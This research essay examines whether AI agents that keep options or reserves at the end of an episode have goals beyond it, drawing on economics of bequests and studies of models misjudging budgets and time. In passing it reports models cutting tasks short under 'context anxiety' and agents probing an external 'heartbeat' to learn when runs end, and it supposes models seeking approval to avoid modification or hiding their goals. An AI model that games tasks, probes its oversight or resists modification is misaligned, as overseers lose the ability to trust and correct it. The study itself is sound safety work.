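A model like this might well spend its reserve if it believed that a grader wanted it to. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may want a grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification or gain influence later, and their measure does not separate these motives. The results make it more plausible that a model would spend its reserve because of how others will judge it, but they do not show that any of these models cared about what happened after the episode.

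### Heirs, medical bills and a sixth offer

Economists face a similar problem when they ask why many retired people spend their savings slowly. Some may want to leave money to their heirs, which corresponds to a carry-over value. Others may be saving for medical bills in case they live to be very old, as an on-episode agent keeps an option it may still need. Kaji and Manresa (2025), in *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, model both motives. In each period, a person weights the value of living on with the remaining money by the chance of survival, and the value of leaving it as an estate by the chance of death.

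To separate saving for future bills from saving for heirs, Kaji and Manresa look at people whose health gets worse. Their life expectancy falls, so they have less reason to save for bills and more reason to save for heirs. The study uses a survey that followed 3,259 single retired people aged 70 and over. Among the better-off, men whose health declined drew on their savings much more than men who stayed healthy, even though the two groups had similar medical expenses. The pattern was much weaker among women. Kaji and Manresa fitted their model to the survey and estimated that the wish to leave a bequest explains between 13 and 19 per cent of savings late in life. The estimate depends on the model, but the reasoning behind it is that as a person's own future gets shorter, a larger part of whatever they still save must be for someone else.

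People may also just like having money. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* shows that this motive can be impossible to distinguish from a wish to pass the money on. If the chance of dying is the same at every age, the two motives can lead to exactly the same spending.

For an agent with a reserve, the equivalent of a future medical bill is another offer. Suppose an on-episode agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a sixth and final offer will follow the fifth. That offer would be worth 0.5 on average, so after the fifth offer the reserve is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the agent. The on-episode agent values nothing after the end, but its five thresholds are then the same as those of the beyond-episode agent with k = 0.4. To tell the two agents apart, an observer has to know whether they believed the fifth offer was the last.

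## How language models judge when an episode ends

In most of the calculations so far, the agent knew which offer was its last, but a language model usually has to estimate this. Its perceived boundary is the point where it expects the episode to end, which may be before or after the real end.

An on-episode agent that expects the episode to go on can look like a beyond-episode agent, as with the possible sixth offer. If it expects seven offers but only five come, it refuses a fifth offer below 0.625 and finishes with its reserve unspent in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 per cent for the beyond-episode agent with k = 0.4. An agent that expects only three offers makes the opposite mistake and accepts the third, however small it is. Either mistake lowers the average reward from 0.775 to about 0.695.

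### Where an episode could end

A language model might treat at least five events as the end of an episode. For all but the last, developers can design training so that rewards depend on what happens afterwards.

| Possible end | What happens there | How training could reward the model for what comes later |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | The model produces a marker that ends its text | Score the whole conversation or task |
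| A context window | The text reaches the greatest length the model can process | Score a task that continues in another window |
| A task | The agent submits its work or gives up | Score several tasks in the same environment together |
| A conversation | The user stops sending messages | Score whether the user comes back, for example |
| Retirement of the weights | The developer stops running the model | Impossible, because nobody updates the weights after that |

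A conversation can contain many replies, and a long task can run through several context windows. What the developers measure determines whether the end of a reply or context window falls inside the incentivized episode. For example, if they test only the finished program, the reward still depends on every reply and context window that went into it.

No reward can depend on what happens after a model is retired, but developers can train the model on invented scenarios in which it learns that it will be retired, and reward some responses over others. So a model that acts to influence what happens after its retirement may be repeating behaviour that earned reward in such a scenario.

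### Context windows and "context anxiety"

A context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any tool output and the model's own writing, so a long coding task can easily fill it. The harness, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its actions, then has to make room.

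A task can continue after the context window fills up. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes two ways of doing this. In compaction, the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on with the shortened history. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent, which receives a structured account of the previous agent's progress and the next steps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds a third, in which a log outside the window stores every event of the session and the harness can fetch any part of it.

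A model may nevertheless act as if its work must end when its context window does. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, around which the company rebuilt its coding agent Devin, was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed the limit was near, even if it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

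Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", a name that describes what the model did without claiming that it felt anything. Instructions at the start of the conversation did not prevent it, so the engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They then found a simpler remedy, which was to switch on a test version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but cap actual use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it judged that it was far from the limit.

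This accidentally tested whether the model's behaviour depended on where it believed the limit was. The model could still use only 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window it knew about. If the shortcuts had depended on how much text the model had already processed, the larger window should not have removed them. However, Cognition published no counts of shortcuts with and without the larger window, and switching to the test version may have changed something besides the model's beliefs about its limit.

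The case is not evidence about whether the model cared what happened after the episode. If unfinished work earns nothing, an on-episode agent should accept lower quality to finish before the window closes. A beyond-episode agent that wants users to have a working program may do the same. Leaving the task incomplete fits both explanations less well than finishing at lower quality would, and may just have been a poor response to a wrong estimate.

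Anthropic had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction alone did not solve it because it didn't give the agent a clean slate, so the engineers used context resets. With Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared, and they could run the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, reporting that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". The newer model may have estimated its limit better, or it may have learned that work continues after compaction, which would have moved its perceived boundary from the end of the window to the end of the task. Testers therefore have to check the perceived boundary again for each new model.

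Sonnet 4.5 also wrote summaries and change logs to files without being told to, both for the user and for its own later reference. It did this more near the end of its context window, and Cognition sometimes saw it use more tokens on summaries than on the problem. This resembles the grid-world agent that gave up points to leave a key for whoever came next, and an observer might conclude that the model cared about what happened after its episode.

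Training could explain these notes without a beyond-episode goal. Cognition inferred from them that training had taught the model to store information outside its context window. If training scored tasks that ran through several windows, notes written in one window could raise the reward at the end of the task. An on-episode agent would then write them too, because the next window would still be part of its incentivized episode. Notes for the user could also be part of the work that training scored. Notes are better evidence of a beyond-episode goal if they can help only after the last event that affects the reward, and if the model knows this. Notes written just before a compaction don't meet these conditions.

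The quality of the notes does not show whether the model cared about the next window either. The notes sometimes left out important details of the task, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system. But a model that cared a great deal could still write poor notes if it could not predict what it would need to know.

### Budget, task and clock

A model can judge how near the end is from the budget it has left, the work still to do, or the time that has passed. Suppose a coding agent has 60,000 tokens left, needs 20,000 to finish its task, and has used 50 minutes of a one-hour limit. The episode will end when the agent finishes the task or in ten minutes, whichever comes first, and the agent won't run out of tokens before then. Sonnet 4.5 misjudged its budget. Models also misjudge the remaining work and the elapsed time, though not always in the same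 direction.

#### How much the task still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate how much more of a resource they will need for a task. They first recorded each model doing the task. Then they replayed the recording up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare that success was impossible. Because they asked during a replay, the tokens used for estimates didn't count toward the total.

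The test covered five models and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, repairs to real software, and managing a simulated warehouse. For the warehouse, the models estimated money, time and storage space instead of tokens. In all 20 combinations of model and task, when a model's estimated range missed the true amount, it was more often too low than too high. So the models tended to expect to finish sooner than they did.

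Skill at the task did little to help models predict how their attempts would go. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 72 per cent of the software repairs, more than any other model, but only 30 per cent of the ranges it gave on its successful attempts contained the true remaining amount. Across all the combinations, the correlation between success at the task and success at predicting whether the attempt would work was only about 0.35.

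On attempts that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt. An agent that expects to finish within its budget does not anticipate being cut off. If it is holding a backup when the budget runs out, it may have kept the backup for later turns it expected to have.

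Training can improve these judgements, but Lin and colleagues found that the improvement transferred poorly between tasks. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from the box-pushing puzzle raised its accuracy at predicting success from 25.5 per cent to about 90. With reinforcement learning added, the share of its ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent. But models trained on the puzzle and tested on the search questions, or the other way round, kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score on the original task. A model that can predict the end of one kind of task may therefore be unable to predict the end of another.

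#### How much time has passed

A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its text and tools. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well agents do this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They gave each agent each task three times, each time asking it to work for the whole of a different stated period. The three periods were typically spaced by factors of four. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

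| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the time requested. It therefore seems to have treated the end of the task, more than the stated time, as the end of the episode. It could also start counting the time late. In one run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then began to pace itself against the 75 seconds and answered 15 minutes after the start.

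Agents that ended on time did not always work until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept, and in another 74 it went back over earlier work. A sleeping agent may hold an option until the last second without having decided to keep it. If nobody makes it an offer during that time, its inaction is no evidence of the threshold at which it would cash out.

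When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to predict how long they would take without a time limit, most forecasts were too high, including 83 per cent of Sol's. This does not contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, who tested different models and mostly asked about tokens, but it means a tester cannot assume that models' forecasts always err in the same direction.

The agents were better at judging how long a finished run had taken, as long as the record contained timestamps or other explicit signs of time. With these clues, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed them, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. A tester who wants an agent to know that its time is nearly up should therefore tell it directly. Hiding the time requires removing clues from the tool output as well as from the instructions.

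An agent may look beyond the information a tester gives it to work out when an episode will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026), which reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. If agents do this, when they think an episode ends may depend on sources the tester didn't intend them to have.

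#### Refusing offers until it is too late

A negotiation with a deadline is similar to the five-offer example, because accepting an offer ends the negotiation, while refusing keeps open the chance of a better deal until time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract as manager and candidate. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this rate and the total time, so they could in principle have worked out how much was left. In one version, they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

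Pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it. The value of the offers hardly changed, but the odds that an agent would accept an offer rose more than sixfold. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations.

Without a countdown, the agents kept refusing offers until the deadline had passed, but they closed nearly every deal when they could count the turns. This makes it much more likely that they failed to track how little time was left, or failed to respond to it, than that they valued something more than a deal. An observer who saw only the negotiations without a countdown might draw the second conclusion.

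Part of the problem seems to have been that the agents did not respond to the approaching deadline. In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. This message did not include the number of seconds left, but it led to even more deals than the countdown. So an agent may read the time correctly and still not change its behaviour as the end approaches.

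Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate the remaining time before each move. This raised the share of deals from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, more than the countdown did, but slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini, from 16.3 to 14.3 per cent. The countdown had a statistically clear benefit in only five of the ten model configurations they compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without it. These models are older than the ones in *AgentTime*, and the exact percentages may not apply to newer systems. The results still show why it may not be enough to tell a model once, at the start, when the episode will end.

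### Agents that stop by themselves

In many tasks, the agent decides when it has finished, so it can end the episode with resources left over even if it places no value on them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 finish with resources left over. Each agent had six days to answer the main research question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. The agents could check their budgets and the time at any point, and their instructions encouraged them to use what remained.

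Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers whose questions the agents had tried to answer then reviewed and rejected both papers.

The money was an option in the sense used here, since it could have paid for further work. But the agents had no evident later use for it, and leaving it unspent did not improve papers that had failed even the agents' own review. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents did not understand how much they could do in a few hours. A person might reasonably stop with seven hours left, but an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents probably treated a finished draft as the end of the episode, and the unspent money was just left over at that point.

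Another run had the opposite result. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, which sent the agent back to work if it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Both the model and the harness had changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. But an agent in a harness like this can't end the episode just by saying it is finished. An unspent resource is more informative when the agent has explicitly refused to trade it for reward than when the agent has simply stopped working.

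### Reading expected length inside the model

Testers can ask a model when it expects to finish, but the question may change its plans, and its answer may not reflect the estimate it acts on. Testers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how many tokens remained in a reply.

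The main tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and up to seven sets of questions. One probe predicted the length of the response from the activations at the end of the prompt. On ordinary-language questions, its average error was between 57 and 88 per cent of the error from always guessing the median length. A second probe predicted the remaining length after every token. It was more accurate than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and question set. In 13 of them, it was also more accurate, by more than one token, than counting down from the estimate at the end of the prompt, so the activations in those cases contained information about the remaining length that the first estimate did not.

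These predictions can rise as well as fall. In a fourth model, Qwen3-4B, Merzouk and colleagues looked at places where the model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider its answer. The predicted remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable points elsewhere it fell by about one. One would expect this if the model had detected that it had more work to do, but the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have been responding to the word itself.

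They also found that adding the direction the probe had found to Llama-3.1-8B's activations made its replies longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. The direction therefore affects what the model does, though a longer reply does not prove that the model expected to write one.

A model could judge how close it is to the end from a plan for the total length, a count of what it has already written, or both. *LARFT* (2026) tests for each with a separate probe. A probe at the first token of the reply tests for a plan, because the model has not yet written anything to count. A probe at the last token tests for a count, which is already present in the network's second layer. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes probes that estimate how far a model has got through long reasoning on mathematics problems. The signal was readable but became weaker in longer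 texts, which most resemble an agent's work on a long task.

All of these probes predict the end of a single reply or piece of reasoning. An agent can finish a reply with hundreds of steps left in its task, so a test of end-of-episode behaviour would need a probe that predicts the steps remaining in the whole episode. Researchers could try to train one on runs where they truthfully tell the agent how many steps are left, then apply it to runs where they don't tell it. If the probe indicated that an agent expected ten more steps when it refused its last offer, the refusal would be poor evidence that the agent cared about what happened after the episode.

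## Other reasons an agent keeps its options at the end

An agent that values nothing after the end might refuse its last offer because it misjudges how much of the episode remains. It might also be following a trained rule against deleting things, or have nothing to gain by acting. To distinguish these reasons from a carry-over value, a tester has to ask what else each one would lead the agent to do.

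### An agent that cannot count the steps

An agent that can't count the five offers does best with a single threshold of 0.585, so under this explanation, the threshold should not fall. A time-aware agent with a carry-over value of 0.4 also refuses low offers at the end, but its threshold falls from 0.762 on the first offer to 0.4 on the last. On the last step, it therefore accepts lower offers than the agent that can't count, even though only the time-aware agent cares about what comes afterwards.

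A carry-over value is also harder to detect when the agent doesn't know the time. If an agent with k = 0.4 can't count the offers either, its best single threshold is 0.668. It then responds differently from the on-episode agent to only about 8 offers in 100, compared with 40 in 100 at the last step when both agents know the time. A tester who withholds the time will therefore suspect more on-episode agents and lose most of the difference the test was meant to find.

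### Doubt that the end is the end

An agent may have read that the fifth offer is the last and not quite believe it. Suppose it gives probability q to one further offer, drawn in the same way as the others. It would accept that offer whatever its size, and an average offer is worth 0.5. A reserve that it still holds after the fifth offer is therefore worth

v(0) = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = q/2

So an on-episode agent with doubt q has exactly the same thresholds as a beyond-episode agent that is certain of the end and has k = q/2. In the earlier example, where a likely sixth offer made an agent behave as if it had a carry-over value of 0.4, q is 0.8. The two agents also finish with their reserve unspent equally often, so no number of five-offer runs will distinguish them.

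One possible further offer can't explain a last threshold above 0.5, because q can't exceed 1. Open-ended doubt can. If the agent gives probability q to another offer after every offer, however many have come, the reserve has a constant value w between offers, and

w = q × (1 + w²)/2, so q = 2w/(1 + w²)

For the last threshold to be 0.4, q must then be 0.69, and for it to be 0.8, q must be 0.976. Doubt of this kind can produce the same behaviour as any carry-over value below 1.

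When the stakes are high, even slight doubt that the episode is over is enough reason for an agent to keep its options. If a coding agent would lose 40 points by needing a backup it had deleted, a 1 per cent chance of needing it gives the backup an expected value of 0.4 points. The doubt may also be reasonable. In one of the research runs that Kirgis and colleagues observed, the harness sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. A model with experience of such harnesses has reason to doubt an announcement that the episode is over.

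If an agent keeps its option because it doubts that the episode is about to end, its threshold should depend on evidence about the end and on what it could still do with the option if the episode went on. For example, learning that any sixth offer would lie between 0 and 0.1 lowers the doubting agent's last threshold from 0.4 to 0.04, but doesn't change the threshold of the agent with k = 0.4.

### A habit from longer tasks

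An agent can know that the last step has come and still act out of habit, in a way that looks like a very strong concern for the future. For example, an agent trained on episodes of 20 offers might learn a threshold for each position. In a five-offer episode it applies the first five thresholds, which fall from 0.916 to 0.899. It refuses nine in ten last offers and finishes 62 per cent of runs with its reserve unspent, against 8.5 per cent for the agent with k = 0.4.

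Training may not have taught the agent what to do on the last step of the long episodes. An agent that plays optimally over 20 offers still has its reserve at the twentieth in only 1.9 per cent of episodes. If it always refused the twentieth offer, it would lose about 1 per cent of its average reward. Carlsmith notes that training can leave small inefficiencies of this kind in place.

If an agent keeps its options open out of habit, it should behave at the end of a short task much as it does in the middle of a long one, and practice on short episodes should weaken the habit. It should also refuse offers for its reserve even when it knows the reserve will disappear at the end. An agent that kept the reserve only for its value after the episode would accept any offer in that case.

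### A rule against deleting things

Developers have good reason to train coding agents not to delete data without permission, and the simplest way is to penalise such deletions at every step. The resulting agent may keep its backup on the last step because it treats deletion as wrong, regardless of who might use the backup later. Such an agent counts as on-episode, like Carlsmith's model that cares only whether its answer is honest.

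Because the rule concerns an act, the refusal should depend on how the tester describes the act and who has allowed it. An agent that follows such a rule would delete the backup once its user gave permission, even if it knew that later users would need it. Without permission, it would refuse even if someone was about to wipe the disk and refusing would help nobody. It would not spend a step making a new backup for later users, but an agent with a large enough carry-over value would. The size of the offer may hardly matter to it, so it could refuse 0.9 as readily as 0.1, whereas the agent with k = 0.4 takes the 0.9.

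The distinction is not always sharp, because training an agent not to delete data could also teach it to care about the data itself. The agent would then want the data to survive after the episode, which is a beyond-episode goal but need not be an alarming one.

### Work graded for its later use

Much of an agent's work is useful after the episode ends, and the people who grade it know this. If a reviewer adds 0.4 to a coding agent's score for leaving a working backup, an on-episode agent should refuse any offer below 0.4 to delete it. In the five-offer example, this grade replaces k in the calculation, so all five thresholds again match those of the beyond-episode agent. An on-episode agent should therefore accept any reward on the last step only if "reward" means the agent's gain after subtracting what graders would have given it for keeping the option.

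Carlsmith shows that grading an action on its predicted results can closely match training on the actual results. Suppose a model acts at time t1, and the action has brought in some gold coins by t5. In ordinary training, the model is updated at t6 based on the number of coins. Alternatively, a person could predict that number at t2, and the model could be updated on the prediction at t3. If the prediction is perfect, the two updates can be identical.

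According to Carlsmith, a model rewarded for actions that look good for a company's long-term profit may learn to aim for the reward. But he also thinks that if the developers judge its actions well enough, the policy that gets the most reward may be one that aims for long-term profit itself. A model trained this way might therefore refuse without having a beyond-episode goal, but the training might also have given it one.

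An agent that wants a good grade and an agent that wants later users to have a backup should behave differently when the graders are mistaken. If the backup is corrupt and the agent knows the reviewer will only check that the file exists, the first agent has no reason to repair it. The second would repair it even if nobody gave it credit. Likewise, only the second agent has any reason to keep a backup that the reviewer doesn't know about.

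### When keeping the option costs nothing

If nobody offers an on-episode agent anything for its option, the agent is indifferent on the last step. Deleting the backup and leaving it alone bring the same reward, so both satisfy the Bellman equation. Most agents will probably leave things as they are, since doing nothing takes no effort. This may be why Kirgis and colleagues' agents left money unspent.

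Deleting the backup may also require an extra tool call. If an on-episode agent values that call at 0.02, it will refuse offers below 0.02, and a tester could mistake this threshold for a tiny carry-over value. Reversing the default would help distinguish the two. If the system deletes the backup at the end unless the agent uses a tool call to keep it, the on-episode agent will let the deletion happen, while an agent with a carry-over value above 0.02 will make the call.

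### What economists learned from retired people's savings

Economists have tried for nearly forty years to separate retired people's wish to leave bequests from their fear of a long life with large medical bills. In *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, Lockwood (2018) fitted a model only to the median wealth of retired people as they aged. The model matched the data about as well without a bequest motive as with one, so saving alone is weak evidence of either motive.

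In an early test of whether people save for their heirs, *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests*, Hurd (1987) followed the same older people for ten years and found that they spent down their savings. Surveys taken at a single moment had often shown that older people had more wealth, which seemed to suggest that they kept saving for their heirs. Hurd also compared parents with childless people. He assumed that only people with children save to leave bequests, so a strong bequest motive should make parents spend more slowly. The parents spent faster, and Hurd concluded that the test offered no support for a bequest motive.

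If parents and childless people were otherwise alike, the comparison could show how much more people save because they have children, but it could not detect a motive that both groups shared. In the survey that Lockwood used, more than half of the people without children said that leaving an inheritance was somewhat or very important to them. Respondents were asked this only once, in 1992, and most of them were younger than the retired people he studied. A tester who compares two models faces the same risk, because two models with the same long-range goals would both look as though they had none.

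De Nardi, French and Jones (2010), in *Why Do the Elderly Save? The Role of Medical Expenses*, measured the rival motive, saving to cover medical costs. They estimated how these costs rise with age and income among single retired people. In the 2009 version of their paper, a 95-year-old in the lowest fifth by income expects to pay $1,700 a year, and one in the highest fifth $15,800. They built these costs into a model of saving and fitted it to people's actual wealth. Between the ages of 74 and 84, the median wealth of the highest fifth fell from $170,000 to $130,000 in both the model and the data. When they removed all medical costs from the model, median wealth fell to $60,000 instead.

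This shows that fear of medical bills could account for much of the saving, at least in a model that fits well. People may also have wanted to leave bequests. The estimates of that motive were, in the paper's words, "very imprecise", partly because the sample contained few very rich people. Removing the bequest motive from the model barely changed saving for most of the sample.

De Nardi, French and Jones also found that ignoring who survives would make the old look much thriftier than they are, because richer people live longer and those still alive at 90 were wealthier to begin with. The agents that still hold a reserve at the last step are likewise a selected group, so a tester should not assume they are typical.

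Lockwood's advance was to look at whether people buy long-term care insurance, as well as how much they save. This insurance pays for nursing homes and similar care, which are among the largest costs that retired Americans face. Someone who saves only in case they need care should find it very attractive, because it would let them spend their savings. Someone who also wants to leave money to heirs needs it less, because if they never need care, their heirs get the money they set aside. A bequest motive of the kind Lockwood estimated therefore raises saving and lowers demand for the insurance, whereas greater patience or fear of risk tends to raise both.

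He fitted his model to the wealth and insurance of 3,386 single retired people aged 65 and over. Among those in their seventies, 5.6 per cent had the insurance. A version of the model that had no bequest motive and matched median wealth predicted 40.1 per cent. With a bequest motive, the model matched saving fairly well and predicted 4.3 per cent. Statistical tests showed that even this version fit imperfectly, but they rejected the version without the motive far more strongly.

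One of Lockwood's simulated cases closely resembles the problem of the unspent reserve. A healthy woman of 67 has $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year. Lockwood gives her no interest in bequests and enough caution to match the saving of real people at about her level of wealth. Without insurance, she still leaves $103,600 on average when she dies, more than half of her initial savings. An observer could tell from her demand for insurance that she has no bequest motive, but might conclude from her estate alone that she loved her heirs. She would pay up to about $97,700 just to be allowed to buy insurance. With the bequest motive that Lockwood estimated, someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to take it.

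People may decline to buy insurance, as they may decline to spend, for reasons other than wanting to leave a bequest. They may plan poorly, have relatives who will care for them, or hope that Medicaid, the public programme for people with few means, will pay. Lockwood answers that these reasons apply mainly to people with little wealth. In the richest quarter of his group, only 12.5 per cent were insured, while his main model without a bequest motive predicted 49.7 per cent. His answer is plausible, but it depends on the model describing rich people's decisions correctly.

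Later work has mostly found that people save in late life both for medical expenses and to leave bequests. Kaji and Manresa, who used the same basic model as De Nardi, French and Jones, found that bequests explain part of late-life saving in every income group. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2025) found that most households save more for medical expenses than for bequests, while richer households and couples save more for bequests.

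An agent can also have both motives. If it gives a sixth offer a 40 per cent chance (q = 0.4) and has a carry-over value of 0.30 (k = 0.30), its last threshold is again 0.4. A second test can separate the two motives. At the fifth offer, a tester offers the agent a small reward x for its reserve and promises a new reserve if a sixth offer comes. An on-episode agent that kept its reserve only for a sixth offer should now accept any x above zero, because the promise covers that use. An agent that is certain of the end and has k = 0.4 still refuses anything below 0.4. The mixed agent's threshold falls to (1 − q) × k, or 0.18. Its thresholds with and without the promise together determine q and k.

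The agent has to believe the promise, as Lockwood's retirees had to trust their insurers. The promise also addresses only one rival explanation, since an agent that refuses out of habit or because of a rule against deletion may refuse this offer too.

### How much one refusal should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a refusal deserves once an observer has estimated how often each kind of agent refuses. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are beyond-episode agents, and that 80 per cent of these keep their option at the last step. Among on-episode models, 40 per cent keep it for one or another of the reasons above. If a model keeps its option, the probability that it is a beyond-episode agent is

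(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08/0.44 = 0.18

Out of 100 models, 8 beyond-episode agents and 36 on-episode agents refuse to give up the option. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a model is a beyond-episode agent from 10 to 18 per cent (8 of 44). If a model gives up the option, the probability falls to 3.6 per cent, assuming that no beyond-episode agent gives it up in order to hide.

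The on-episode models matter most here because there are so many of them. If every beyond-episode agent refused, instead of 80 per cent, the probability after a refusal would rise only from 18 to 22 per cent. Fewer refusals by on-episode models would make a much larger difference:

| Share of on-episode models that keep the option | Probability of a beyond-episode agent after one refusal |
|---|---|
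| 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% |

Repeating the same test may not help. If each refusal were independent of the last, three in a row would raise the probability to 47 per cent. But a model's habits and trained rules persist from one run to the next. If the 36 on-episode and 8 beyond-episode models that refused once would refuse every time, a hundred more refusals would leave the probability at 18 per cent.

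A different choice can still change the probability that a model which refuses is a beyond-episode agent. Suppose that 27 of those 36 on-episode models had refused only because they expected another offer. They now accept a small reward with the promise of a new reserve, while the other 9 and the 8 beyond-episode agents refuse again. Of the 17 models that refused both times, 8 are beyond-episode agents, so the probability is now 8/17, or 47 per cent.

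## Experiments on last-round behaviour and a test that separates the explanations

The closest evidence on what language models do at a known ending comes from repeated games with an announced last round. These games contain something like an option, because a player can keep the other player's goodwill by cooperating or trade it for points by defecting. But the goodwill disappears when the game ends, so these games don't directly test whether a model would keep something for later.

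### Goodwill as an option

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more in that round whatever the other player does.

Repeating the game gives a player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. If two rounds remain and both have cooperated so far, cooperating and then defecting earns the player 3 + 5 = 8 points, while cooperating twice or defecting twice earns 6. The best plan is therefore to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Like the reserve in the five-offer example, the opponent's willingness to cooperate is valuable only while another round remains.

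If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, nothing they do in round 9 can affect round 10, so both should defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round when each player knows that the other will follow it. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, it predicts defection only at the end.

### Ten announced rounds

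*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Its analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences of games in which cooperating helps the other players, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave the total number of rounds, the current round and the full history. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

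| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

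People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of the last rounds of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of its 61 last rounds. An agent that cared only about points within the episode, and knew when it would end, would do the same against an opponent like tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10.

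Affonso gives two possible explanations for the Claude results. These models may value cooperation for its own sake, and their written reasoning did mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. Or they may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. He acknowledges that his experiment cannot rule out this second explanation.

Neither reading requires a goal beyond the episode. A model that values fair play can act on that value within round 10, because cooperating gives the other player points immediately. An unspent reserve, by contrast, helps nobody until the episode is over. Affonso's sample prompt also lists the payoffs and asks for a choice without telling the model to maximise its points, so a model that cooperated at the end may not have treated this as giving up any reward.

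Simple generosity does not explain the Claude results well. Suppose a player values each of the opponent's points at w times one of its own. In the last round of the standard game, it should cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3w is more than 5, which requires w to be above 2/3. It should cooperate with a defector if 5w is more than 1 + w, which requires w to be above only 1/4. So a player generous enough to cooperate with cooperators should also cooperate with defectors. But across all rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time when the opponent had just cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time when it had just defected. This looks much more like a norm of returning what one receives.

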